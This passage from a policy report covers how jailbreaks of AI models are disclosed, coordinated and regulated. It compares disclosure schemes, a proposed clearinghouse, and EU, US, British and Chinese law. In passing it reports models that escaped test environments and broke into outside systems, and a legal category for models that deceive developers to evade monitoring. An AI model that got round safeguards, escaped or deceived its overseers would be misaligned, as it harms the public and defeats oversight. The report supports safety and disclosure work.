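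*ADVERSA* also used well-known types of attack, but its author judged that publishing the exact wording would help attackers more than researchers. Both decisions are reasonable, because a study that measures failures can usually omit the exact wording that a study of language needs. The author's decision not to notify Anthropic, Google or OpenAI before publication is harder to defend. The author argued that the techniques were already public and not specific to any model, but familiar techniques still get past some safeguards, and the developers could have used the working prompts to find out why their safeguards had failed.

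### Two jailbreaks under MLCommons' criteria

Maple and colleagues say decisions about what to release should take account of a weakness's severity, transferability, scalability, patchability and wider consequences. Two hypothetical jailbreaks show how much these factors can vary. The "insult prompt" is a role-play that makes one company's chatbot swear at its user. The user has to adjust it by hand each time, and the company can block it within a day. The "pathogen script" automatically rewrites questions so that five commercial models and two open-weight ones give detailed help with growing a dangerous virus.

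| Criterion | Insult prompt | Pathogen script | Details this is a reason to withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity: how bad the result could be | Trivial | Possibly catastrophic | The model's answers and the questions that produced them |
| Transferability: whether it works on other models | One model | Seven models | The exact wording, and the list of affected models until their developers have been able to respond |
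| Scalability: how cheaply someone can repeat it | By hand | Automatically | The code and any reusable template |
| Patchability: whether developers can stop it | Within a day | Only partly, and not on downloaded copies | The working method, permanently if no reliable fix exists |

Maple and colleagues do not match each criterion to particular details, so the last column is only one way of applying their scheme. Whoever found the insult prompt could publish everything once the company had blocked it, and publishing sooner would do little harm. Whoever found the pathogen script could eventually disclose that a universal biology jailbreak existed and how long each company took to respond. Even a general description of the method might reveal too much if a specialist could rebuild the script from it.

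Severity should matter most in deciding whether to publish a jailbreak. There is little reason to keep secret a trick that makes every model swear, even though it works across models and may be impossible to patch. When a jailbreak is dangerous enough to keep secret, how long it stays secret should depend partly on whether developers can fix it. For example, if a script that elicits dangerous information about pathogens worked on only one commercial model, and its developer could reliably block the whole method, the finder might later publish the method but should still withhold the model's answers.

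MLCommons published an overall grade and resilience gap for each of the eight models it tested. It reported results for each hazard only as averages across all the models, because its automated grader made too many errors and it had only 24 original requests per hazard. It withheld the prompts, the code and the names of the specific attacks, but kept full records for authorised auditors.

Better measurements would not settle every decision about what to publish. For indiscriminate weapons, MLCommons expects to keep publishing only averages across models. For child sexual exploitation, it plans to publish each model's results once it can give margins of error, because child-safety experts said these results would help organisations that respond to such abuse.

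FAR.AI named the models that failed in each dangerous domain, including biological and chemical weapons. Naming them could direct an attacker to the weakest model, but an attacker can also find it by trying one model after another. Most customers cannot run such a test, so they probably gain more from the disclosure than attackers do.

### Where the software model fits

Researchers have already used the software disclosure model for an AI flaw. In 2023, a team at Google found a way to make ChatGPT reveal parts of its training data. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) describes how the team told OpenAI privately and published after 90 days. The same process could work for many jailbreaks.

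Deciding when to publish is harder when several companies are affected. Suppose five developers need 3, 10, 20, 45 and 120 days to block the same jailbreak. Publishing on day 3 would leave four of them exposed, while waiting for all five would delay publication until 75 days after the other four had finished. A fixed limit of 90 days would leave one developer exposed but give it a reason to hurry. CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of software vulnerabilities, has decades of experience with the same problem.

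Deciding when a jailbreak has been repaired is a less familiar problem. Users can usually check which version of a program they have, but Cattell and colleagues point out that they often cannot see the version of a hosted model. A finder may be unable to reproduce a flaw after the developer changes the model, and because a model's answers vary, a working attack is not clearly distinct from a failed one. If a jailbreak's success rate falls from 80% to 5%, the finder and the developer could reasonably disagree about whether it is fixed. They could agree on a threshold in advance, or use a calendar deadline that applies whether or not the jailbreak is fixed.

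The software approach to disclosure fits jailbreaks worst when the harm lies in what the AI system writes. MITRE, which manages the standard catalogue of software flaws, defines a vulnerability by its damage to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component. A chatbot that explains how to make a nerve agent fits that definition poorly, because it may leak no data and keep running normally. Evidence of a jailbreak can also be dangerous or illegal to hold, which is rarely true of a software crash log.

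### Coordinated Flaw Disclosure

Cattell and colleagues would therefore replace "vulnerability" with "flaw", meaning any unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated intent and scope. The developer would state both in an extended model card, a document that describes the model to its users. The intent section gives the model's purpose, with measurable targets where possible. One of their examples is an image generator intended to produce pictures that are safe for work and for children. The scope section lists known problems that the developer cannot or does not intend to fix within a year.

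Someone who jailbroke that image generator would submit the prompts along with the pictures it should not have made. The developer would check whether the evidence supported the report, and then whether the behaviour broke the promises on the card. The developer could also reject the report on statistical grounds, for example if the finder had picked out a few rare mistakes and presented them as typical.

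The finder could appeal any rejection to an independent panel, which could examine confidential data that the developer would not show the finder. If the panel upheld the report, the developer's repair process would begin. Software would store the examples and rerun them periodically, because a flaw can return in a later version.

An appeals panel would address one of the main complaints about current bounties, that developers alone judge reports about their own models. The plan's weak point is that the developer writes the card and can promise little in it, which leaves few promises to break. Cattell and colleagues' own sample scope statement describes a language model with no protections, for which prompt injections are out of scope.

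They partly address this with a "common use" clause, which brings a purpose into scope if enough people use a model for it, even if the developer never planned for it. The panel could also recommend public disclosure of a harmful problem that remained out of scope. But the clause suits jailbreaks badly, because very few people ask a model for help with a weapon. A short list of outcomes that no card could exclude from scope would work better.

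Hundreds of red-teamers tried the process at the DEF CON hacking conference in 2024, with model cards, statistical reports and an adjudication panel. Longpre and colleagues, one of whom co-wrote the original proposal, say this showed that structured outside testing is feasible at scale. But the participating developers had agreed to respond, so the event could not show what a panel would achieve if a developer refused.

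### The British agencies' advice

*From bugs to bypasses*, a joint post from September 2025 by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute, considers how software vulnerability disclosure could be adapted to AI safeguards. The two bodies support inviting the public to report "safeguard bypasses", their term for jailbreaks and similar failures, but this is different from telling finders to publish the bypasses. Professional Security reports that their advice covers both bounty and disclosure programmes, and draws on the institute's experience of judging a red-teaming contest run by Gray Swan.

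Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* lists the main principles for programmes that invite outsiders to report safeguard bypasses. A programme should have a clear scope, so participants know what counts as success. The developer should finish its internal reviews and address the weaknesses they reveal before inviting outsiders. Reports should be easy to track and reproduce, for instance with unique identifiers and tools for copying and sharing a conversation.

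The agencies warn that sorting reports can take a lot of work, and that a programme does not by itself make a model safer. Their advice to begin with an internal review is sensible, because otherwise a company may spend its bounty money on problems its own staff could have found. But they leave several of the hardest questions to further research, including how companies should handle attacks that work on several models, how to judge severity without knowing where a model is in use, and how open a programme should be.

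### FLARE-AI

FLARE-AI (Flaw Reporting for AI) is designed to get one report to several organisations. Before designing it, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems run by developers, security agencies and incident databases. Only three accepted anonymous reports, and eight had some process for sharing reports or coordinating with others. Their forms ranged from 7 fields on OpenAI's Bugcrowd form to 53 on one run by MITRE.

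The longer forms did not always collect the information developers needed. To reproduce a problem, a developer may have to know the model version, the user's location and whether the user reached the model through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. Most reporting systems had a field only for the model's name or left the rest to a free-text box. Only CERT/CC and Google asked whether the finder had already published the flaw or planned to, although recipients said they needed to know this to decide which reports were urgent.

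Between June and August 2025, the team also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Finders wanted a short form but recipients wanted plenty of detail, so the form has six required fields and up to 30 in total, and shows only the questions relevant to the case. The first questions cover whether the flaw has caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the form blocks the report and directs the person to the appropriate authorities.

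After completing the report, the finder can download it or choose recipients from a list the system suggests. The report is in a standard format that recipients' software can read, and it can include the finder's publication plans, such as publishing within 30 days. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that reporting a flaw to a dozen organisations separately could take a day or more.

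FLARE-AI does not keep reports on its own servers by default, so an attacker who broke in should not find a collection of jailbreaks. It also sends technical details to developers but only public information to incident databases. These are good precautions, but every recipient still keeps its own copy, so the security of a report sent to twelve organisations depends on the least careful of them. Security researchers also warned the team that reports differing by only a few words could flood the system.

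The system delivers reports to recipients, which can include a coordinator, but it does not coordinate what happens next. It sets no embargo, pays no reward, and leaves each recipient to judge severity.

### Sharing between developers

Developers can also warn each other directly. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* (March 2025) reports that all member companies of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had agreed to share information about jailbreaks and other weaknesses, threats to their models, and dangerous capabilities. The agreement is voluntary and mainly concerns serious risks such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks. The Forum had already helped notify researchers at other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks.

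The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, from February 2026, says that members have used the agreement to exchange collections of jailbreaks and information about better safeguards. The Forum's legal arrangements protect trade secrets and help members comply with antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors. The Forum plans to try sharing with companies outside its membership, beginning with other leading developers.

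Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, told a US House committee in June 2026 that strengthening such channels would be faster and more effective than creating new institutions. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) also asks for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export law. The Forum similarly argues for clearer legal protections in a May issue brief (Frontier Model Forum, 2026).

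Meserole is probably right about speed, since the members already know each other and have signed the necessary agreements. But the six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) do not include SpaceXAI, whose Grok 4.5 had the most universal jailbreaks in FAR.AI's test. The agreement also doesn't give independent finders a way to submit a report, and outsiders cannot tell how often members share jailbreaks or how quickly they act on them.

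### The clearinghouse proposal

In AI Frontiers, Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave ask developers for four immediate changes. Non-disclosure agreements should keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. The agreements should also let researchers tell governments and other affected developers. Companies should publish detailed criteria for what counts as a severe jailbreak, and ideally allow appeals to an independent expert. If a company overruled the expert, its leadership would have to approve the decision, and its published statistics would have to include it.

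Their other two requests are for year-round reporting programmes that cover many kinds of harm, and for companies to share jailbreak data with each other regularly and publish figures on how much they share. None of this needs a new institution. The narrower non-disclosure terms look especially easy to adopt, because Anthropic already lets people who find cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 tell other developers.

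In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse, modelled on CERT/CC. It would verify the finder's identity, test the jailbreak and grade it against a common standard, with help from outside specialists. It would then notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo long enough for a reasonable repair. Afterwards it would help the finder publish a safe account, pay a bounty funded by the developers, and report how many jailbreaks each model had and how long they took to fix.

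Google doubts that disclosure programmes are the right answer for jailbreaks, arguing that repairs require "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". That may be true of the underlying weakness, but blocking one reported technique is often much quicker.

The main proposals and arrangements differ as follows.

| | Who receives the report | Who grades it | Embargo | Who may know | Who pays the finder |
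|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated Flaw Disclosure | The developer | The developer, with appeal to a panel | No fixed length; cites a 90-day case | The public, through a catalogue of recognised flaws | No payment proposed |
| British agencies' advice | The developer running the programme | Left open | No length proposed | Left open | The developer, if it runs a bounty |
| FLARE-AI | Recipients the finder chooses | Each recipient | None imposed; the finder states a plan | The chosen recipients | Nobody |
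| Independent clearinghouse | The clearinghouse, then all affected developers | The clearinghouse and outside specialists | Limited, with a reasonable time to fix | Affected developers and governments, then the public in general terms | Participating developers |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Member companies | No common grade required | No publication date | Members only, for now | Nobody |

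Several of these arrangements could work together. A finder could use FLARE-AI to file a report with a clearinghouse. The clearinghouse could use an appeals panel like the one Cattell and colleagues propose, and it could pass fixes to the Forum's members. The clearinghouse is the only arrangement in the table that would receive a report from an outsider, grade it independently and notify everyone affected.

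### What could go wrong with a clearinghouse

A clearinghouse would have to hold some of the most dangerous jailbreaks, which thieves would want and a dishonest employee could sell. CERT/CC runs a similar risk by holding details of unpatched software flaws, but a stolen jailbreak may stay useful for longer.

The clearinghouse would have to store some material, because it would need each prompt to grade it, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want it to host shared data for training classifiers. It could store the prompts and harmful answers separately, and delete the answers once specialists had graded them. The Forum's members already exchange collections of jailbreaks, so a clearinghouse would mainly increase an existing danger.

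The clearinghouse's funders might also gain too much influence. Developers would pay the bounties and help write the grading standard, and a company that disliked its grades could threaten to withdraw. Fixed contributions, set several years ahead and paid into a common fund, would weaken that threat. The clearinghouse should also let finders appeal and publish its statistics without the developers' approval. Outside testers need oversight too, since organisations like Gleave's FAR.AI might hope for grading contracts.

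An extra organisation can delay warnings to developers. If specialists had to finish grading a biology jailbreak before anyone told the developers, attackers could use it for longer. The organisation would do better to run a quick test on each company's model, notify the companies whose models are vulnerable the same day, and finish grading later. The quick test would also filter out duplicates and false reports, which would help with Meserole's concern that too much information can hide the most important warnings. If attackers were already using the jailbreak, waiting even for the test might be a mistake.

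The hardest problem is that a clearinghouse could not force a developer to fix a jailbreak. A software coordinator can publish a flaw that a company ignores, which gives the company a strong reason to respond. A jailbreak coordinator would lack this leverage. It could not responsibly publish the pathogen script, however badly a developer behaved, because the public would bear the harm.

A coordinator could still announce that a named company had left a severe jailbreak unfixed for 90 days. The announcement would probably worry a business that sells to banks and hospitals, but it might have little effect on one that promotes its model as less restricted. It would not affect open-weight copies that people already have. Large customers could add pressure by buying only from developers that take part, and a government could require a response.

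### What is in use so far

No independent clearinghouse yet does everything that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose. The Forum's members are using its agreement, and FLARE-AI opened to the public as a demonstration in July 2026. Zhu and colleagues said at its launch that it could deliver reports to only a few organisations, although finders could download a report and send it to others themselves.

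CERT/CC is the most promising of the early recipients. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that FLARE-AI connects to the system CERT/CC uses for ordinary software flaws. CERT/CC staff can review a report, contact the affected companies, give the flaw an official identifier and publish a note about it, so finders have an experienced coordinator without having to wait for a new institution. But CERT/CC arranges disclosure only when its staff think a report warrants it. Its tools were also built for software flaws, so it is unclear how it would handle a jailbreak whose only harm is a dangerous answer.

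## What does the law require when safeguards can be bypassed?

Developers join most jailbreak-reporting schemes voluntarily, and they can ignore a report unless a law requires them to act. Few laws mention jailbreaks. The strictest require developers of the most capable models to test their safeguards, but largely let them decide how strong those safeguards must be. Most firm reporting deadlines start only after someone has been harmed.

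A hypothetical case makes the laws easier to compare. A researcher outside the company finds a universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers about chemical and biological weapons from a leading commercial model. The researcher tells the developer privately, and nobody has misused the technique. Under each law, did the developer have to test for such a jailbreak, did its safeguards have to meet a stated standard, and must it now report the jailbreak to the authorities?

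### The EU AI Act

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to carry out and document adversarial testing to find and reduce that risk. These are models so capable that they could seriously harm public health, safety or society on a large scale. Jailbreaking is a standard form of adversarial testing, so the developer in the example had to look for jailbreaks.

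Article 55 also requires developers to report serious incidents without undue delay and to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The cybersecurity duty is mainly about stopping people from stealing the model or gaining unauthorised access to it, and jailbreaking a chatbot from an ordinary account involves neither.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the details. Signing is optional, but a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it meets Article 55. Following the code is not conclusive proof of compliance. The European Commission says most relevant developers have signed, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among them.

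The Code mentions jailbreaking by name. Signatories must make their safeguards "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", taking into account how they release the model. They must test the safeguards with state-of-the-art techniques and put in at least as much effort as the attackers they are worried about. They must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed or they have searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

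The Code sets no number for "sufficiently robust". Each developer defines the level of risk it will accept, justifies that level, and allows for the chance that someone will get past its safeguards. One company might decide that a universal weapons jailbreak should take an expert at least forty hours to find, and another might choose five. Both could comply if their justifications satisfied the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. A developer that finds the risk unacceptable by its own criteria must still hold back, restrict or withdraw the model until it has fixed the problem.

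### Does an unused jailbreak count as an incident?

The Code's deadlines for reporting a serious incident depend on the harm. A developer has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment. Each period starts when the developer learns of its model's involvement. The example involves no harm yet, so none of these deadlines applies.

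The Code also recognises a "near miss", when a serious incident could have happened but did not. It is debatable whether discovering a jailbreak counts, since nobody in the example tried to make a weapon. But the developer may have to tell the AI Office anyway. Before launch, it must send the office a Model Report explaining why the model's risks are acceptable, and it must update the report if it has reason to believe that something has materially undermined this explanation. If the developer had argued that its safeguards would keep novices from getting help with a pathogen, a universal jailbreak that unlocks such help would seem to undermine the argument.

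This duty gives the developer more time and discretion than the one for serious incidents. The developer has a "reasonable" time to complete the update, then five business days to share it with the AI Office. A company that blocked the technique within a week might conclude that its original explanation still held and report nothing. The EU therefore comes close to requiring a report in the example, but the developer is the first to judge whether one is due.

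### A stricter rule for sexual images

European Union law is stricter about sexual images than about weapons. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments to the AI Act, bans certain AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban applies from December 2, 2026. *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a summary by the law firm Paul Weiss, notes that the ban covers general-purpose image, video and audio generators as well as apps built to undress people in photographs.

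A company that never intended its system to make such images still breaks the law if two conditions are met. First, the images are a foreseeable and reproducible result that users can get without significant technical modification. Second, the company lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to "reliably prevent" them and to correct misuse that it observes or that others report. Under the regulation's preamble, this includes misuse by people who bypass the safeguards. Also under the preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely.

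If the researcher's jailbreak had produced these images instead of weapons advice, the developer would have a clear reason to repair the safeguard once it received the report, even if it had met the state of the art until then. The repair would not have to be perfect, because the Digital Omnibus requires only corrections that are reasonable for the system, taking into account whether the developer released it openly.

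The difference between the two subjects makes more sense as a matter of proof than of the worst possible outcome, since a pathogen could kill far more people than an image could. A regulator can see whether a system produced a sexual image of a real person, but it takes specialists to judge whether an answer about a virus would help an attacker.

The new rule is still vague. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, points out that the Commission's February 2025 guidelines on banned practices do not cover it. Companies therefore have less official guidance on what "reliably" means than on the older bans.

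### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties in Article 55 have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. The Commission can now demand documents, get access to models for evaluation and require corrective measures, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that a company that ignores its obligations can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

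The AI Office first used its powers in late August, when it asked developers for information. Accounts differ on who received the requests. *AI Round-Up* (Wright, 2026) dates them to August 24 and says they reportedly went to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) counts more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. The Commission did not name the recipients, according to Nemko Digital's *EU orders leading AI labs to detail security practices*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said only that the requests did not go to every provider.

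The requests came after several models had escaped from test environments and broken into outside systems, which is different from a jailbreak. Wright reports that the office asked how companies test for cybersecurity risks and what keeps their models from taking unauthorized actions. An information request is only a first step, and it doesn't show that the office would treat a weak safeguard as a violation.

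The office's ability to prove such a violation depends partly on its staff. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that 40 people there work on AI safety. They have to assess every leading developer's account of its own safeguards, and a specialist team can take weeks to design and run a single jailbreak test. The office will probably have to use its power to commission outside evaluators.

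### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU also regulates the security of software and connected devices through the Cyber Resilience Act. Since September 11, 2026, this law has required manufacturers to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning due within 24 hours. The Digital Omnibus confirms that some AI systems fall under both this law and the AI Act. However, two definitions in the Cyber Resilience Act make it poorly suited to jailbreaks.

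The Act's definition of a product covers software sold in the EU, along with any remote processing the software needs to work. A chatbot app that depends on its developer's servers may well qualify, but a model that people reach only through a website probably does not.

The other is the definition of an actively exploited vulnerability, which requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited a weakness in a system without its owner's permission. A prompt injection that steals files through someone's AI assistant fits this definition well. A jailbreak fits less clearly, because the attacker uses their own account and the software may keep working normally. A regulator could argue that a jailbreak still qualifies because the developer owns the servers and forbids bypassing its safeguards, but the definition was evidently written with intrusions in mind.

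The hypothetical jailbreak would not trigger the reporting duty under either interpretation, because nobody has exploited it maliciously. The developer could still report it voluntarily. From December 2027, the Act will also require manufacturers to have a coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy, though a company could presumably exclude jailbreaks, as many do now.

### California and New York

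California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. They must publish and follow a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including help with biological or chemical weapons. The law does not specifically require jailbreak tests or set a required level of resistance to jailbreaks, but a developer that promises such tests in its framework must carry them out.

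The fine can reach $1 million per violation. But Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that it is legally unclear what counts as violating a framework. That depends heavily on the framework's wording, which the developer chooses.

SB 53 also requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or to the authorities within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition covers four situations:

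- someone gains access to the model's parameters, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

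Only the last situation must be reported even if no harm occurs, and it concerns a model that deceives people, whereas a jailbreak usually involves a person deceiving a model. The developer in the example would therefore not have to report the universal jailbreak in California, but it would have to report a model that tricked its own monitoring system.

New York's original bill came closer than California's law to covering jailbreaks. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have required developers to report a "critical failure of any technical or administrative controls" that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if no harm had occurred. A universal jailbreak for weapons could well have met that test. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it much closer to California's law.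 The amended act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, so New York will get reports sooner than California. But its list of reportable incidents largely follows California's and probably doesn't cover jailbreaks that nobody has misused.

### Federal law in the United States

US federal law imposes no general duty to report dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused harm, as CNA explained in September 2026. Some broader laws could apply after a jailbreak. Publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misleads consumers, for instance by hiding known weaknesses or making false claims about its safeguards.

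The consumer rule could matter in the example if the developer's website said that nobody had ever found a universal jailbreak. Leaving that claim up after the researcher's report would be risky. A company that had said nothing about its safeguards would face less risk, which gives developers a small incentive to say little.

Under President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, developers can choose to submit a model for government review up to 30 days before its release. Wright reports that the resulting framework exempts open-weight models, although officials may include them once they become capable enough. The White House has not published the testing criteria, so outsiders cannot tell how thoroughly officials check for jailbreaks or what results they would consider worrying.

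Section 2(d) of the order also set up a clearinghouse for cybersecurity vulnerabilities, run jointly by several agencies. It is separate from the independent jailbreak clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave have proposed. The name of the government clearinghouse suggests that it covers ordinary software flaws, which AI models now find in large numbers. When Anthropic agreed to take part, it separately promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks. That promise would hardly have been necessary if the clearinghouse already received such reports routinely.

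Congress has been considering stronger rules, including a bill that would require AI companies to report dangerous behaviour by their systems, such as attempts to evade human oversight. CNA also describes Senate proposals that would make companies show they had taken reasonable steps to prevent harm. One would let the commerce secretary ask for evidence under a "duty of care". Depending on its final wording, a duty of care could cover weak safeguards, while the reporting bill seems aimed mainly at models that misbehave on their own. Bills that Congress has not passed when its current term ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

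Without a reporting duty, officials may first hear about a jailbreak from a competitor, as they did in June. The government can still act after such a report, as it did then by using export controls to get Fable 5 taken offline.

### Britain and China

Britain has no general AI law. Developers decide whether to give the country's AI Security Institute a model before release, and Anthropic refused to do so with Mythos 5.1. The Online Safety Act 2023 covers some chatbots, such as those that search the web or let users share content, and requires their providers to reduce the risk from illegal material. The Act has no specific rule for a universal jailbreak that a company learns about privately.

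China regulates what a model produces. Its 2023 rules apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public. A company that finds illegal content must stop the model from generating it, correct the problem (for instance by retraining), and report it to the authorities, even if the content has hurt no one. If a researcher showed a Chinese developer that its chatbot gave instructions for a chemical weapon, the developer would probably have to report it.

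China also sets numerical targets in a technical standard for generative AI services, which calls for a model to refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample that it ought to answer. The second target discourages developers from passing the test by refusing everything. But refusing 95% of sampled questions is weak evidence that a model would resist someone who keeps rewording one of them. The rules also serve political censorship, so a Chinese developer's "safe" model may be one that refuses to criticise the government.

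### The same jailbreak under each law

The table applies each regime to the invented case, a universal weapons jailbreak that an outsider has found and nobody has misused.

| Regime | Must the developer test for jailbreaks? | Must safeguards reach a stated standard? | Must it report this jailbreak? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the Code of Practice | Yes | "Sufficiently robust", with no number | Probably, by updating its Model Report, but without a firm deadline |
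| EU Cyber Resilience Act | No specific duty | None for jailbreaks | No, since nobody has exploited it |
| California's SB 53 | Only if its own framework promises this | Only what its framework promises | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much as in California | Much as in California | Probably not |
| US federal law | No general duty; review before release is voluntary | No | No general duty; Anthropic has promised to do so |
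| Britain | No general duty | No | No general duty |
| China, for public services there | Safety assessment with sampled questions | Yes, numerical refusal rates | Probably, as illegal content |

A developer could learn of a very dangerous jailbreak and have no clear duty to report it to any Western government by a fixed deadline. This gap is widest in the United States, where most leading developers are based.

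### Can the law demand a minimum?

Lawmakers could close part of the gap with a performance standard, which sets a result that safeguards must achieve. The standard would have to require a minimum level of resistance rather than forbid any bypass because, as critics usually point out, no developer can make a model that resists every jailbreak. Governments similarly require cars to pass crash tests, even though car makers cannot prevent every death in a crash.

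METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a model document from an AI evaluation nonprofit, illustrates what such a minimum might look like, though METR does not present it as a recommended law. Before releasing a model that could help novices make biological or chemical weapons, the framework's imaginary developer must check that thousands of hours of red-teaming cannot find a universal jailbreak. The minimum for cyberattacks is much lower, requiring only "best-effort" refusal training and filters.

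A target in hours is easy to understand, but its meaning depends on who does the testing. If a tester has the same chance of success in every hour, then 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak give 95% confidence that testers of that kind need at least

1,000 / 3 ≈ 333 hours

on average to find one. Better testers might need far less. Fable 5 survived more than 1,000 hours in Anthropic's bug bounty, but specialists at Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test. A legal standard would therefore have to say who attacks the model, what they know about its safeguards, and whether they can adapt to its answers.

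The number of hours matters just as much. Judging by the times the institute has published, a rule that safeguards must withstand its specialists for 100 hours might keep every leading model off the market. That would be close to the ban on new models that Anthropic warned about in June. Only the weakest safeguards would fail a one-hour rule. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard avoids this problem because it requires only defences that other developers already use, and Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro would still have failed it.

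A fixed test also gives developers a reason to prepare for that test alone. To prevent this, testers would have to keep some attacks secret and replace them regularly, which legislators are poorly placed to do. A better law would set a minimum standard for a few subjects, such as biological weapons, and leave the test to a technical agency. The agency should also limit how many harmless questions a model may refuse, as China's standard does. Open-weight models would need separate treatment, because we can't predict how an altered copy will behave from a safeguard test on the original.

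### What a duty of process leaves open

The EU and California mostly impose a duty of process, which requires the developer to assess its risks, choose suitable safeguards and document what it did. The law then does not need rewriting whenever someone invents a new attack or a better classifier, which is useful when the technology changes every few months. A company can also match its safeguards to its own model instead of meeting a target designed for another.

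A company can follow its process faithfully and still have poor safeguards. Stelling and colleagues scored the published safety frameworks of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. In many frameworks, the company wrote that it "may consider" an important step, such as pausing development, or would take it "as appropriate", which made it hard for an outsider to tell whether the company had kept its promise.

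These scores measure only what companies have written down, and a company may do more in practice. Matching the standards of nuclear power is also a lot to ask of a young industry. But Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company adopting its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 51%, which suggests that much of the vagueness is a choice.

California's law may encourage developers to make vague promises. The state's attorney general can check a promise of "no universal jailbreak in 2,000 hours of expert testing", but can check almost nothing in a promise of "appropriate safeguards". If developers are fined for breaking their own promises, careful lawyers will advise them to make fewer. The Code of Practice handles this better because the AI Office can reject a weak justification, but only if it has enough experts to recognise one.

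### Reporting before anyone is hurt

A duty to report near misses would require developers to tell an authority about serious jailbreaks before someone misused them. It would not require agreement on how strong a safeguard must be. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed experts on a measure that combined reporting incidents and near misses with sharing information about security threats. Depending on the type of risk, between 70% and 91% agreed that the measure would effectively reduce it, and 98% thought the measure technically feasible. Support for near-miss reports alone may be lower.

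The main benefit of reporting jailbreaks to an authority is that it could spot patterns no single company can see. If three developers reported the same kind of jailbreak within a month, the authority could warn the others. It would also learn how long repairs take, which it would need to know before setting a sensible performance standard.

A badly designed reporting duty could do harm. If it covered every jailbreak, serious reports would be hard to find among those of trivial variants. It could also punish the most careful developers, because companies that test their models more thoroughly find more to report. After June, a company might reasonably fear that an honest report would get its product banned.

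A narrow reporting duty would solve much of this. It could cover only jailbreaks that work on a wide range of requests about weapons or major cyberattacks and give real help beyond what is already available, which is roughly what the new severity scales are meant to measure. The developer could have three days to report that the jailbreak exists, which models it affects and how the repair is going, and could leave out the prompt. The EU's Code already states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, and a near-miss law could include the same assurance. The law should also require developers to test for these jailbreaks, so that they cannot avoid the duty by not testing.

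This seems the best place for US lawmakers to start. It costs developers little, it doesn't require solving the measurement problem first, and New York's legislature has already passed a version of it. It would not strengthen a model's weak safeguards, so lawmakers would still have to set a minimum standard later for the most dangerous subjects.

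## Who is responsible for harm done with a jailbroken model?

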